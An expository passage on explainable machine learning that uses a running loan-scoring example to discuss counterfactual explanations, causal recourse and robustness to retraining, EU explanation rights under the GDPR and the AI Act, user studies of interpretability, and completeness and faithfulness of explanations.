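Researchers have since named the qualities that these examples show or lack. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the other output on it. The same test applies when a language model writes a counterfactual about its own answer. A counterfactual is minimal if it changes the input no more than needed. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) call this proximity in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. A sparse counterfactual changes few features, a plausible one resembles real inputs, and an actionable one requires only changes that the person can make. A set of counterfactuals is diverse if its members reach the same output through different changes.

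Sparsity depends on the distance formula. Adding up absolute changes, as the MAD formula does, tends to concentrate the change in a few features. Squaring the changes tends to spread it over more features, because two small changes then add less to the distance than one large one. For the loan applicant, the nearest counterfactual under plain squared distance has an income of about 40.3, a debt of 9.3 and 3.7 years in employment. It is valid, but it is hard to say what the applicant should learn from it.

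The qualities also conflict. Another applicant has an income of 33, a debt of 3 and one year in employment, which gives a score of 32. If the lender rules out advice to wait, the nearest counterfactual is a debt of −1, at a distance of 0.8. Debt can't be negative, so the lender has to accept a more distant counterfactual to get a plausible one. The nearest plausible option is to clear the debt and earn 2 more, at a distance of 0.85, but that changes two features. Changing only one means earning 8 more, at a distance of 1. The applicant might well prefer either option, but the distance formula doesn't take that preference into account.

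Wachter and colleagues accept that the closest counterfactual may not be the most helpful one. They recommend giving several, chosen with consideration for what the person can change. Whether counterfactuals improve people's understanding of a model is a separate question that requires experiments with people.

### The same calculation can fool a model

Machine learning researchers already had a name, adversarial perturbation, for the smallest change that alters a classifier's output. They call the altered input an adversarial example. In image recognition, the change can be so slight that a person barely sees it, yet the classifier gives the image a different label. DeepFool produces such images by searching for the smallest change that alters the label. Wachter and colleagues describe this as "a counterfactual by a different name".

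An adversarial example is valid and close to the original. It is usually not sparse, because most methods make tiny changes to many pixels. It also tends to be implausible. Wachter and colleagues suggest informally that the altered images lie just outside the space of real images, where the classifier had no training data. The statement "the label would have been different if these 40,000 pixels had each been slightly lighter" may be true, but a person who wants to know why the model labelled the image a cat learns almost nothing from it.

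A better distance formula would only partly remove the difference between adversarial perturbations and counterfactual explanations. When an adversarial perturbation turns "cat" into "toaster", the picture still shows a cat, so the new label is a mistake. When an applicant's income really rises to 50, approval may be the right decision. But the model would also approve an applicant who earned 40 and wrote 50 on the form, because it receives the same numbers in both cases. The search for counterfactuals doesn't distinguish these cases either. Wachter and colleagues thought researchers would need a better description of what real images are like before they could rely on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

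### Changing the input and changing the world

A counterfactual about the input holds everything else constant, but in the world, changing one thing often changes others. Lewis pointed out that no possible world differs from ours only in that kangaroos have no tails, because at least their tracks in the sand would be different too.

The refused applicant might read that an income of 50 would have been enough and find a new job that pays that much. If the lender counts only years with the current employer, changing jobs resets years employed to zero. The new score is 50 − 20 + 0 = 30, the same as before, and the lender refuses again. The explanation was valid, since an application with an income of 50, a debt of 10 and two years in employment does score 40. But the applicant raised their income in a way that also changed their years employed. To make up for the lost years, the new job would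 have to pay 60.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, use the same kind of case and add the opposite one, an employee who stays in the same job and waits for a raise. An applicant who earned 45 after one more year in the same job would score 45 − 20 + 15 = 40. They would get the loan with less income than the first counterfactual required and less time in the job than the third.

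Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, built a method around this distinction. Recourse means being able to reverse an unfavourable decision by acting. The method searches for the action that takes the least effort, rather than for the nearest input, and uses a causal model to predict each action's effects. This model is a set of equations that give each feature as a function of the features that influence it, plus a remainder for everything else about the person.

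In their example, a lender grants a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, which makes $200,000. Counterfactuals that treat the two features as independent recommend either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. The calculation then has three steps:

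1. Work out the applicant's remainder. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance comes from other sources.
2. Change the feature that the applicant acts on, here by setting the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate what follows. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, just enough. A raise of $10,000 achieves what the counterfactual said would take $25,000.

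Ignoring causes can therefore make advice too demanding, as it does here, or useless, as it is for the applicant who changes jobs. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if those features do not affect any others. They also distinguish features a person can act on, such as a bank balance, from those that can change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score. Race belongs to neither group because it cannot change.

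They tried the method on a German credit dataset. For one 32-year-old man whom the model classed as a risk, the usual approach in effect recommended waiting six years, while theirs recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less. Across 50 such people, the older approach recommended actions that took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on a simple causal model fitted to the data, so they illustrate the method more than they predict how much effort real borrowers would save.

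Wachter and colleagues had left causes out on purpose, because accurate causal models are hard to build and they doubted that lenders could explain them to the public. They also wanted counterfactuals to help people find errors in their records. If a clerk typed an income of 40 for someone who earns 50, correcting the entry changes only the income, as the counterfactual assumes. The causal objection applies more strongly when the applicant treats the explanation as a plan. Karimi and colleagues conclude that "contrastive" would be a better word than "counterfactual" for explanations that ignore causes.

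### Who chooses among the counterfactuals

The loan applicant has infinitely many valid counterfactuals. For example, an income of 45 with a debt of 7.5 would also change the output. Barocas and colleagues object that choosing one is a substantial decision, although it looks like a technicality.

The scale used to measure distance can change the advice an applicant gets. A second lender might use the same formula but have customers whose incomes vary more and whose years in employment vary less, with MADs of 20, 5 and 1. The distances become 0.5 for income, 1 for debt and 2 for years employed. This lender would tell the same applicant to earn more, while the first would tell them to wait, even though only the other people in the data differ. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure a change by the money, effort or time it requires of the person, but they add that this varies from person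 to person and that the lender seldom knows it.

A lender's own interests may also affect which counterfactual it offers. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so a counterfactual has to lead to a loan at a particular rate. According to Barocas and colleagues, a lender could pick the rate it thinks right for the applicant or the one that brings in the most profit. The applicant may not realise that different changes could have led to a cheaper loan.

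A lender could offer several counterfactuals and let applicants choose, since they know their own lives best, or give them a tool for trying out changes. Barocas and colleagues think both would help, but both bring the lender closer to disclosing its model, which many lenders want to keep secret. Three counterfactuals are enough to reveal the loan formula. If an applicant would just reach the threshold with 10 thousand more income, 5 thousand less debt or 2 more years, then a thousand of debt counts twice as much as a thousand of income, and a year counts five times as much as a thousand of income. An applicant who guesses that the model is a weighted sum then knows the whole rule for approval. Three counterfactuals would reveal much less about a large neural network, though a tool that allowed unlimited trials could eventually reveal a good deal.

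A lender could tailor a single explanation to each applicant by asking about their circumstances, but it would then need to know about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because an explanation meant to increase people's autonomy would require them to give up privacy, which is part of autonomy.

### When the model changes

Saving money or staying in a job takes time, and lenders retrain their models. Suppose the applicant waits two years, as advised, but the lender retrains its model in the meantime, and each year in employment now adds four points instead of five. The application now scores 40 − 20 + 16 = 36, and the lender refuses it. A minimal counterfactual is especially vulnerable to retraining because it sits on the decision boundary, where almost any unfavourable shift leaves it on the wrong side.

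According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If an applicant made the changes described in the explanation, the lender would have to grant the loan, even if its current model would reject the application. This would protect the applicant, but it would also commit lenders to loans that their latest data may give them reason to refuse.

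Most technical work has tried to find counterfactuals that remain valid when the model changes. In the example, five years in employment would satisfy both the old and new formulas, but at a distance of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Nobody knows the new model in advance, so the methods must make assumptions about it. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a method that lets the user set how strongly a group of models must favour the desired output on average. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) derives a guarantee that holds for model changes up to a stated size.

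How well these methods work depends on how the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six of them and two ordinary methods on four datasets. They generated counterfactuals for each neural network, then checked them against new versions of the network made in eight ways. Some versions had slightly altered weights, while others were retrained on a resampled dataset or on the same data with a different random start.

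Slightly altering the weights changed about 1% of the networks' predictions, while retraining on resampled data changed about 5%. Some methods offer guarantees only against small changes to the weights. On a breast cancer dataset, counterfactuals from one such method stayed valid in 94% of cases after small weight changes but in only 11% after retraining from a new random start. This retraining used the same data and network design, so the failures came from chance in the training process.

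The most reliable method, called RobX, moves a counterfactual towards real past cases around which the model's output is stable. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived in every test, but under its stricter setting they required larger changes than those of any other method. Distance alone did not explain the high survival rate, because using the nearest past case with the desired output required changes about as large as the robust methods did, yet was 12 to 18 percentage points less reliable on three of the four datasets. Kostrzewa and Zięba used small networks and produced all the new versions themselves, so the high survival rates might not hold for a lender that changes its model after a recession.

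Ganesh and colleagues argue that robustness also has a social drawback. They prove that if models are flexible enough to fit any pattern in their training data, a point is more likely to stay favourable after retraining the more strongly favourable cases dominate there. Robust advice therefore directs people towards places where many applicants have already succeeded, and these mostly reflect the habits of the majority. In tests on 36 datasets, advice that survived retraining more often usually came with a larger gap between groups in how hard it was to obtain a favourable decision.

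Their remedy is to make the lender share the work. Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate, so they could deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If a piece of advice has probability p of surviving under a randomly chosen model, the probability that at least one of k such models honours it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Advice with a 60% chance of surviving under one model has about a 94% chance if the lender can choose among three. But the formula covers one applicant, and a lender has to use the same model for everyone. In the experiments, picking the best of 10 or 100 models still raised the share of advice that survived, mostly where that share had been moderate, but did not always save all of it. Some people's advice may survive only under one model and other people's only under another, so somebody has to decide whose advice to break. A commitment to choose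 models this way is much weaker than the promise Wachter and colleagues wanted, but lenders may be more willing to accept it.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

A valid counterfactual gives the model's output at one other point, but not between that point and the original or beyond it. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their current job but not those with five or more. An applicant who is told "four years" and reapplies after five, to be safe, is no longer favoured. The loan formula rewards every extra year, so waiting longer can't hurt an applicant there, but someone who has seen only the counterfactual can't know that.

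A counterfactual explanation can also mislead by omitting a feature. Someone told to raise their income and reduce their debt may change jobs to do it, not knowing that length of employment also counts. Wachter and colleagues give a related warning about discrimination: a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged is not evidence that the output didn't depend on race, although one that changes it is evidence that it did. In their law school example, the explanations for white students never mentioned race, even though the same network produced all five explanations.

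Barocas and colleagues think that the preference for easy changes makes this worse. A search for features that an applicant can readily alter will leave out those that nobody can alter, even if they contributed most to the refusal. American credit law instead requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four. One officially suggested method is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. This can identify a serious weakness that a counterfactual would omit, but the lender need not state how much each factor would have to change, or even in which direction.

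Wachter and colleagues intended their explanations to be this narrow. They wanted to give people the least information that would let them challenge a decision or obtain a better one without understanding the model. A single true and checkable statement may be enough for that, but it is a poor basis for judging whether the model is fair or sensible. Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistical analysis over individual explanations for finding bias.

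### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. It mentioned an explanation of a decision only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force. They proposed counterfactuals partly as explanations that companies could provide voluntarily.

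The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025) has since superseded that reading. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, gives them a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

The customer refused the €10 telephone contract, whom the judgment calls CK, had asked for that information. Dun & Bradstreet had given her a score and stated that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but claimed that a trade secret protected it from saying more. The score suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Viennese court concluded that she needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each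 factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also concluded that the company should give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice reasoned from the purpose of the right. People are entitled to contest an automated decision and give their point of view, and they can't do so effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. A company therefore can't provide only the algorithm, or excuse itself because its system is complicated. If CK's actual assessment differed from the equal weighting she was told about, the company has to explain the difference.

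One paragraph of the judgment comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. The judges wrote that the Viennese court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. The paragraph allows this kind of explanation but doesn't require it, and it covers changes in the data, not advice about what to do. The company must also explain the procedure and principles it applied. A lender that sent only "with a debt of 5, you would have been approved" could argue that the explanation was clear, but might still have to show that it described enough of the procedure.

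The judgment also addresses the conflict between explaining a model usefully and keeping it secret. A company that invokes a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides case by case how much the customer may see. Austria cannot keep a rule that normally denies access when a trade secret is involved.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision affects them significantly, and in their view harmfully, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The explanation doesn't have to include a counterfactual. The right can apply even if a human made the final decision with the system's help, but only where other EU law doesn't already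 provide the same right. It can cover loan refusals, because systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, states that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026 and that the amendments postpone only particular obligations. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, states that the rules for the group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main obligations for high-risk systems, which suggests that it applies from the earlier date. But the right exists only where a system counts as high-risk, so a lender could argue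 that it has no effect until the later date. In the meantime, an applicant refused by a fully automated system can rely on the GDPR.

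## Interpretability: whether people understand the explanation

European law entitles some people to an explanation they can understand, but a judge can only guess from reading the explanation whether a customer will understand it. Researchers can measure interpretability by counting the parts of an explanation, timing people while they use it, scoring their answers to questions about the model, or asking them how clear they found it. These measures sometimes give conflicting results, partly because researchers mean different things by interpretability.

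### What has to be interpretable

For Gilpin and colleagues, interpretability depends on the reader as well as the description. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to give a human an explanation or presentation that they can understand. This definition treats interpretability as an ability of the system and does not specify which human, but Doshi-Velez and Kim do expect readers to differ. A clinician already thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, so an explanation can use that category without defining it. Experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. Readers also have different amounts of time, from moments at a patient's bedside to days in a laboratory.

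Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that the term "interpretability" covers more than one property. He separates post hoc explanation from transparency, which can belong to the whole model, to its parts or to its training procedure. The parts are transparent if each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, and the training procedure is transparent if it provably settles on a unique solution. A weighted sum may have a transparent training procedure but too many terms for anyone to work through the whole model. Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. He therefore wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which sense they mean.

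Räz accepts that interpretability depends partly on the audience but argues that it isn't purely subjective. An applicant may feel sure they understand the loan formula (income − 2 × debt + 5 × years employed, with approval at 40), but if they expect more debt to raise their score, they have misunderstood it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treats interpretability as something that nobody can set or observe directly. Researchers can change how a model is presented, such as the number of features it uses, and measure how well people can then predict its outputs or notice its errors, for example. On this view, a model can do well on one outcome and badly on another, so researchers have to test each outcome by experiment.

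### Counting the parts

The easiest way to measure interpretability is by size. Researchers count the rules in a rule list, the levels in a decision tree, or the nonzero weights in a weighted sum. The loan formula has three nonzero weights. If the lender added 40 features with weights of zero, the count would still be three, because a reader could ignore them.

Two ways of counting a model's size may give very different impressions of how easy it is to understand. Lipton points out that a decision tree can be large even when each decision takes only a short path through it. A tree that asks every applicant ten yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 questions in total. An applicant checking one refusal has to follow only ten of them, but a regulator who wants to know the whole policy has to read them all.

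Counts are also hard to compare across different kinds of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, or typical past cases, when a single prototype can hold much more information than a single feature. Counts also don't measure whether the features mean anything to people. If the lender renamed income, debt and years employed as V1, V2 and V3, the formula would be harder to understand but would have the same number of features. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable.

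### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task. To evaluate a system that offers homework hints, for example, researchers would check whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using the benefit of human-written explanations as a baseline. Application-grounded evaluation provides the most direct evidence, but it takes a lot of time and effort, especially when the users are doctors or other experts.

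In human-grounded evaluation, researchers give people a simplified task, and the participants can often be members of the public. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what would have to change in the input to get a different output. For example, a researcher could show people the loan formula and a refused application, then ask how much less debt would have led to approval.

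Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, and show that their method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though it may also suit methods at an early stage or cases where such experiments would be unethical. For example, a method that produces trees with six levels instead of nine makes models easier to understand only if shallower trees help readers.

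Only about one in three studies of counterfactual explanations included any evaluation with users, according to a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues cited in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022). Those evaluations often had weak statistical power (the ability to detect a real effect) and poor reproducibility.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

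Lage and colleagues ran six human-grounded experiments to find out which features of an explanation make it hard to use. They wrote sets of rules, resembling the output of a learning algorithm, that recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens. Participants knew nothing about the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. They answered three kinds of question: what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one fact about the alien changed.

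The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 367. They excluded most of the others for failing practice questions, so the results describe people who could already follow rules of this kind. The table gives the estimated extra time participants took to reach a correct answer.

| Addition to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
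|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both food and medicine. Length had significant effects for only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect for either.

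A concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. A lender's rules might keep mentioning applicants with "debt above 10 and less than three years employed". The lender could write this out each time or define it once as "stretched". In experiments by Lage and colleagues, participants took about 8 seconds longer with defined concepts when the topic was food and 13 seconds longer when it was medicine. The researchers had expected the definitions to help, and suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. A designer who shortens an explanation by inventing new terms may therefore make it slower to read.

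Questions about a change were harder than questions about what the system would recommend. Participants took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them, depending on the experiment, and got more of them wrong. Someone who can follow a rule to a decision may still struggle to work out what would reverse it, which is one reason to give people a counterfactual explanation as well as the rule.

Complexity had no clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, which they think is why participants responded to the difficulty by taking more time. People in a hurry might make more mistakes instead.

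The difficulty a new concept adds probably also depends on the reader, since a clinician already knows what a developmental condition is. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, advise caution in applying findings from experiments about alien illnesses to real medical advice, because people judge explanations partly by what they already know.

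### Whether a clear model helps people notice its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people a more familiar task, estimating the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or all eight, and some participants could see its weights while others saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments, every version predicted the same prices, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

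The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's prediction.

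The last two apartments were unusual, and one of them had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

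In a third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. This time, seeing the weights did not significantly affect how well they corrected its errors. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted earlier participants from the apartment itself. People who understood the model may also have anchored on their own guess at its inflated price.

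The fourth experiment therefore left out the guessing. About half of its 800 participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's weights corrected it less, as before, but with the warning the difference was no longer significant. The effect appeared even though nobody had guessed the model's prediction, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain it, and distraction seems more likely.

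Clear models can still help people find errors. The researchers saw from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and used this to design the unusual apartments. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The weights helped people who were looking for faults and had time to study the model, but hindered people who were trying to price an apartment. The researchers tested only members of the public with linear models of apartment prices, so experts or other kinds of model might give different results.

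### Learning from counterfactuals

Kuhl and colleagues tested whether a counterfactual teaches people more when it is realistic or when it is as close as possible to the original input. They recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk to play a game about running a zoo for aliens. Players chose how much of each of five plants to feed the aliens, and the pack of aliens grew or shrank depending on the diet. After every two choices, the game showed them a diet that would have given a better result. One group received the closest counterfactual, while the other received only diets that appeared in the model's training data.

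Under the game's hidden rule, more of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the diet contained one or two units of plant 4 or at least four units of plant 5. Players learned less about this rule from realistic examples than from the closest counterfactuals, although the researchers had expected realistic examples to help.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people may find a counterfactual more believable when it resembles what actually happened, even if it doesn't resemble the training data. Another possible reason is that small changes are easier to learn from. Suppose a player feeds the aliens three units of plant 2, none of plant 4 and three of plant 5. Adding one unit of plant 5 would satisfy the rule and show which change mattered. A diet from the training data might also satisfy the rule, but change plants 1 and 3 as well, which have no effect. A lender that chooses realistic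 counterfactuals to avoid, for example, recommending a negative debt may therefore make its model harder for people to learn.

### Understanding a model and feeling that one does

In a survey after the game, the two groups of players did not differ in how they rated the explanations, including their usefulness. Researchers relying only on the survey would have concluded that the two kinds of counterfactual worked equally well.

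Ratings sometimes agree with performance. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, participants generally rated an explanation harder to use when it took them longer. But the researchers caution that the ratings may partly reflect pay, because online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

People's confidence in a model is also an unreliable guide to how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, participants were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they followed both equally closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

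*HIVE* (2021), which presents a framework for testing explanations of image classifiers on people, reports that participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. An explanation can accurately describe why a model made a wrong prediction, as when a classifier calls an orange object a basketball because of its colour. But someone who treats a convincing explanation as a sign that the prediction is correct will often be misled. Participants still preferred a model with explanations to one without.

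Trust in a diagnosis can depend on the disease as well as the explanation. Woodcock and colleagues showed 750 people a video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar disease. The chatbot gave a counterfactual, listed the symptoms that influenced the diagnosis, appealed to other people's experience, or gave no explanation. The type of explanation did not significantly affect trust in the migraine diagnosis (p = 0.65). For temporal arteritis, the evidence of a difference was weak (p = 0.09), but the researchers conclude that explanations matter more when people know less about a disease. Trust also differed between the two diseases among people who received no explanation, so a trust score doesn't measure the effect of the explanation alone.

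Explanations that increase users' trust can also make them rely on a system too much. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision-support systems in which very detailed explanations had both effects. Short or absent explanations prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust.

### When researchers reward persuasion

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warns that testing explanations on people can make the explanations worse. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Methods that do well in user tests are more likely to be published and then imitated by other researchers, so the field could gradually favour persuasive explanations without anyone intending to mislead.

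Gilpin and colleagues warn that human evaluations favour simpler descriptions. The evidence for such a preference is mixed. Woodcock and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred to explain a woman's weight gain, fatigue and nausea by pregnancy rather than by a separate cause for each symptom. But Woodcock and colleagues also cite studies in more natural settings where complexity made explanations more satisfying.

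Herman's own concern is broader than simplicity. People trust models that match their expectations, so an explanation may score well because it agrees with a user's mistaken beliefs. One of Herman's proposals is to make this influence explicit by adding a term to the quantity that an explanation method minimises:

C × Σᵢ (user's expectation for input i − explanation's prediction for input i)²

C, a number between 0 and 1, represents how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. A larger C moves the explanation closer to what they already believe.

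For example, an applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 20 and two years in employment scores 60 − 40 + 10 = 30 under the loan formula, so the lender refuses. A user who thinks the score is simply the income expects 60. Suppose the method chooses the explanation's prediction, e, for this applicant by minimising its squared distance from the model's score plus Herman's term. With C at 0.5, it minimises

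(e − 30)² + 0.5 × (e − 60)²

The minimum is at e = 40, the threshold for approval. The explanation would therefore be that the lender approves an applicant whom it actually refuses. The user might well find this easier to believe than the truth.

Herman also proposes separating description from persuasion. Researchers would first build the explanation that best matches the model, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and then cut it to ten levels so that people can read it. They could check the full tree against the model without participants, and would need user tests only for the shortened version.

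## Completeness: how much of the behaviour the explanation covers

Herman's proposal to separate description from persuasion assumes that researchers can check a description against the model without asking people what they think of it. Part of that check is completeness, but researchers use the word for several properties. It can mean that an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, that its scores add up to a particular output, or that it includes all the evidence the model used. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others.

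### Four kinds of evaluation

Most of the work that Gilpin and colleagues surveyed evaluated explanations in one of four ways.

The most direct way to measure completeness is to compare the explanation with the original model. This suits proxy models because they produce their own outputs. An evaluator can run the proxy and the original model on the same loan applications and count how often their outputs differ.

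Many explanations, such as salience maps, have no outputs to compare with the model's, so researchers test them on a substitute task. A salience map implies that some parts of a photograph matter more to the classifier than others. An evaluator can cover each part in turn, run the classifier on each altered copy and record how much the output changes. This takes a lot of computation, but it measures the classifier's sensitivity directly, and the evaluator can then check how closely the map matches the measurements.

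Researchers can also test whether an explanation reveals a bias that they know a model has. Gilpin and colleagues describe such a test of concept activation vectors, a method that looks for human concepts inside a network. Researchers train versions of a network on different sets of pictures, with the name of the object written across each picture. The name is more reliable in some sets than in others, so some networks learn to depend on the text and others don't. The method should detect this dependence only in the networks that have it.

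People can judge whether an explanation seems reasonable, or use it to predict what the model will do. An explanation may seem reasonable just because it matches what people expected of the model, so only their predictions measure completeness.

An explanation can do well in one evaluation and badly in another. For example, "This network reads the written name" correctly identifies a bias, but nobody could use it to predict the network's output for a picture without text.

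### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

Gilpin and colleagues define completeness as a combination of accuracy and coverage. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers, lists them separately, as correctness and completeness, among twelve properties of a good explanation. Correctness is how faithful the explanation is to the model ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the model's behaviour it covers ("the whole truth"). The other properties include compactness, or size, and coherence, or agreement with what people already believe.

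The loan formula (income − 2 × debt + 5 × years employed, with approval at 40) shows the difference between coverage and correctness. "Each thousand of debt lowers the score by two points" is correct but covers only one feature. "The lender approves everyone who earns at least 40 and refuses everyone else" covers every application but is wrong about the refused applicant, who earns exactly 40. Under Gilpin and colleagues' definition, its errors also make it less complete.

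The review further divides completeness into reasoning-completeness, which is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes, and output-completeness, which is how well the explanation accounts for the model's outputs. The lender that approves anyone with a guarantor, or with both a high income and low debt, could use either of two programs that read the application's features in different orders. The approval rule predicts every output of both programs, so it is fully output-complete for each, but it is less reasoning-complete because it leaves out the order in which they read the features. Researchers who study the inside of networks use "completeness" to mean whether a proposed circuit includes every part involved in a behaviour.

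*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) uses "complete" in another sense, for explanations that can together answer any relevant question about an output. In its example, a classifier labels a bird as a spoonbill, and a method explains why by highlighting the bird's head and its round, pink body. An ornithologist who knows that flamingos have a similar body may then ask why the label is not "flamingo", and the answer is that the bird's neck lacks an S-shaped curve. Neither answer is complete alone. AlRegib and Prabhushankar add that the highlighted features are correlated with the output and need not be its causes, so a set of answers could be complete in this sense without being correct.

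The review also examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third supported the method only with examples, and 58% included a quantitative evaluation. Most papers with a quantitative evaluation measured only one or two of the twelve properties. The papers most often measured coherence (whether the explanation looks right) and output-completeness (whether it matches the model's outputs), ahead of correctness (whether it is true of the model).

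### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's output. "Your debt counted against you" is faithful to the loan formula but far from complete, because it leaves out income and employment. An explanation can also be output-complete without being faithful. The two guarantor programs give the same outputs, so if the lender used one, a description of the other would match every output without reflecting what produced it.

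*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction. They think this may be the worst combination, because an unconvincing explanation would at least make the judge cautious.

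Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing, so they would accept more of the correct outputs and fewer of the mistakes, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals, as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

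*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) also warns against confusing faithfulness with a sound justification of the correct answer. A faithful explanation of the classifier that calls every orange object a basketball would cite the object's colour, which does not soundly justify the answer even when the object is a basketball.

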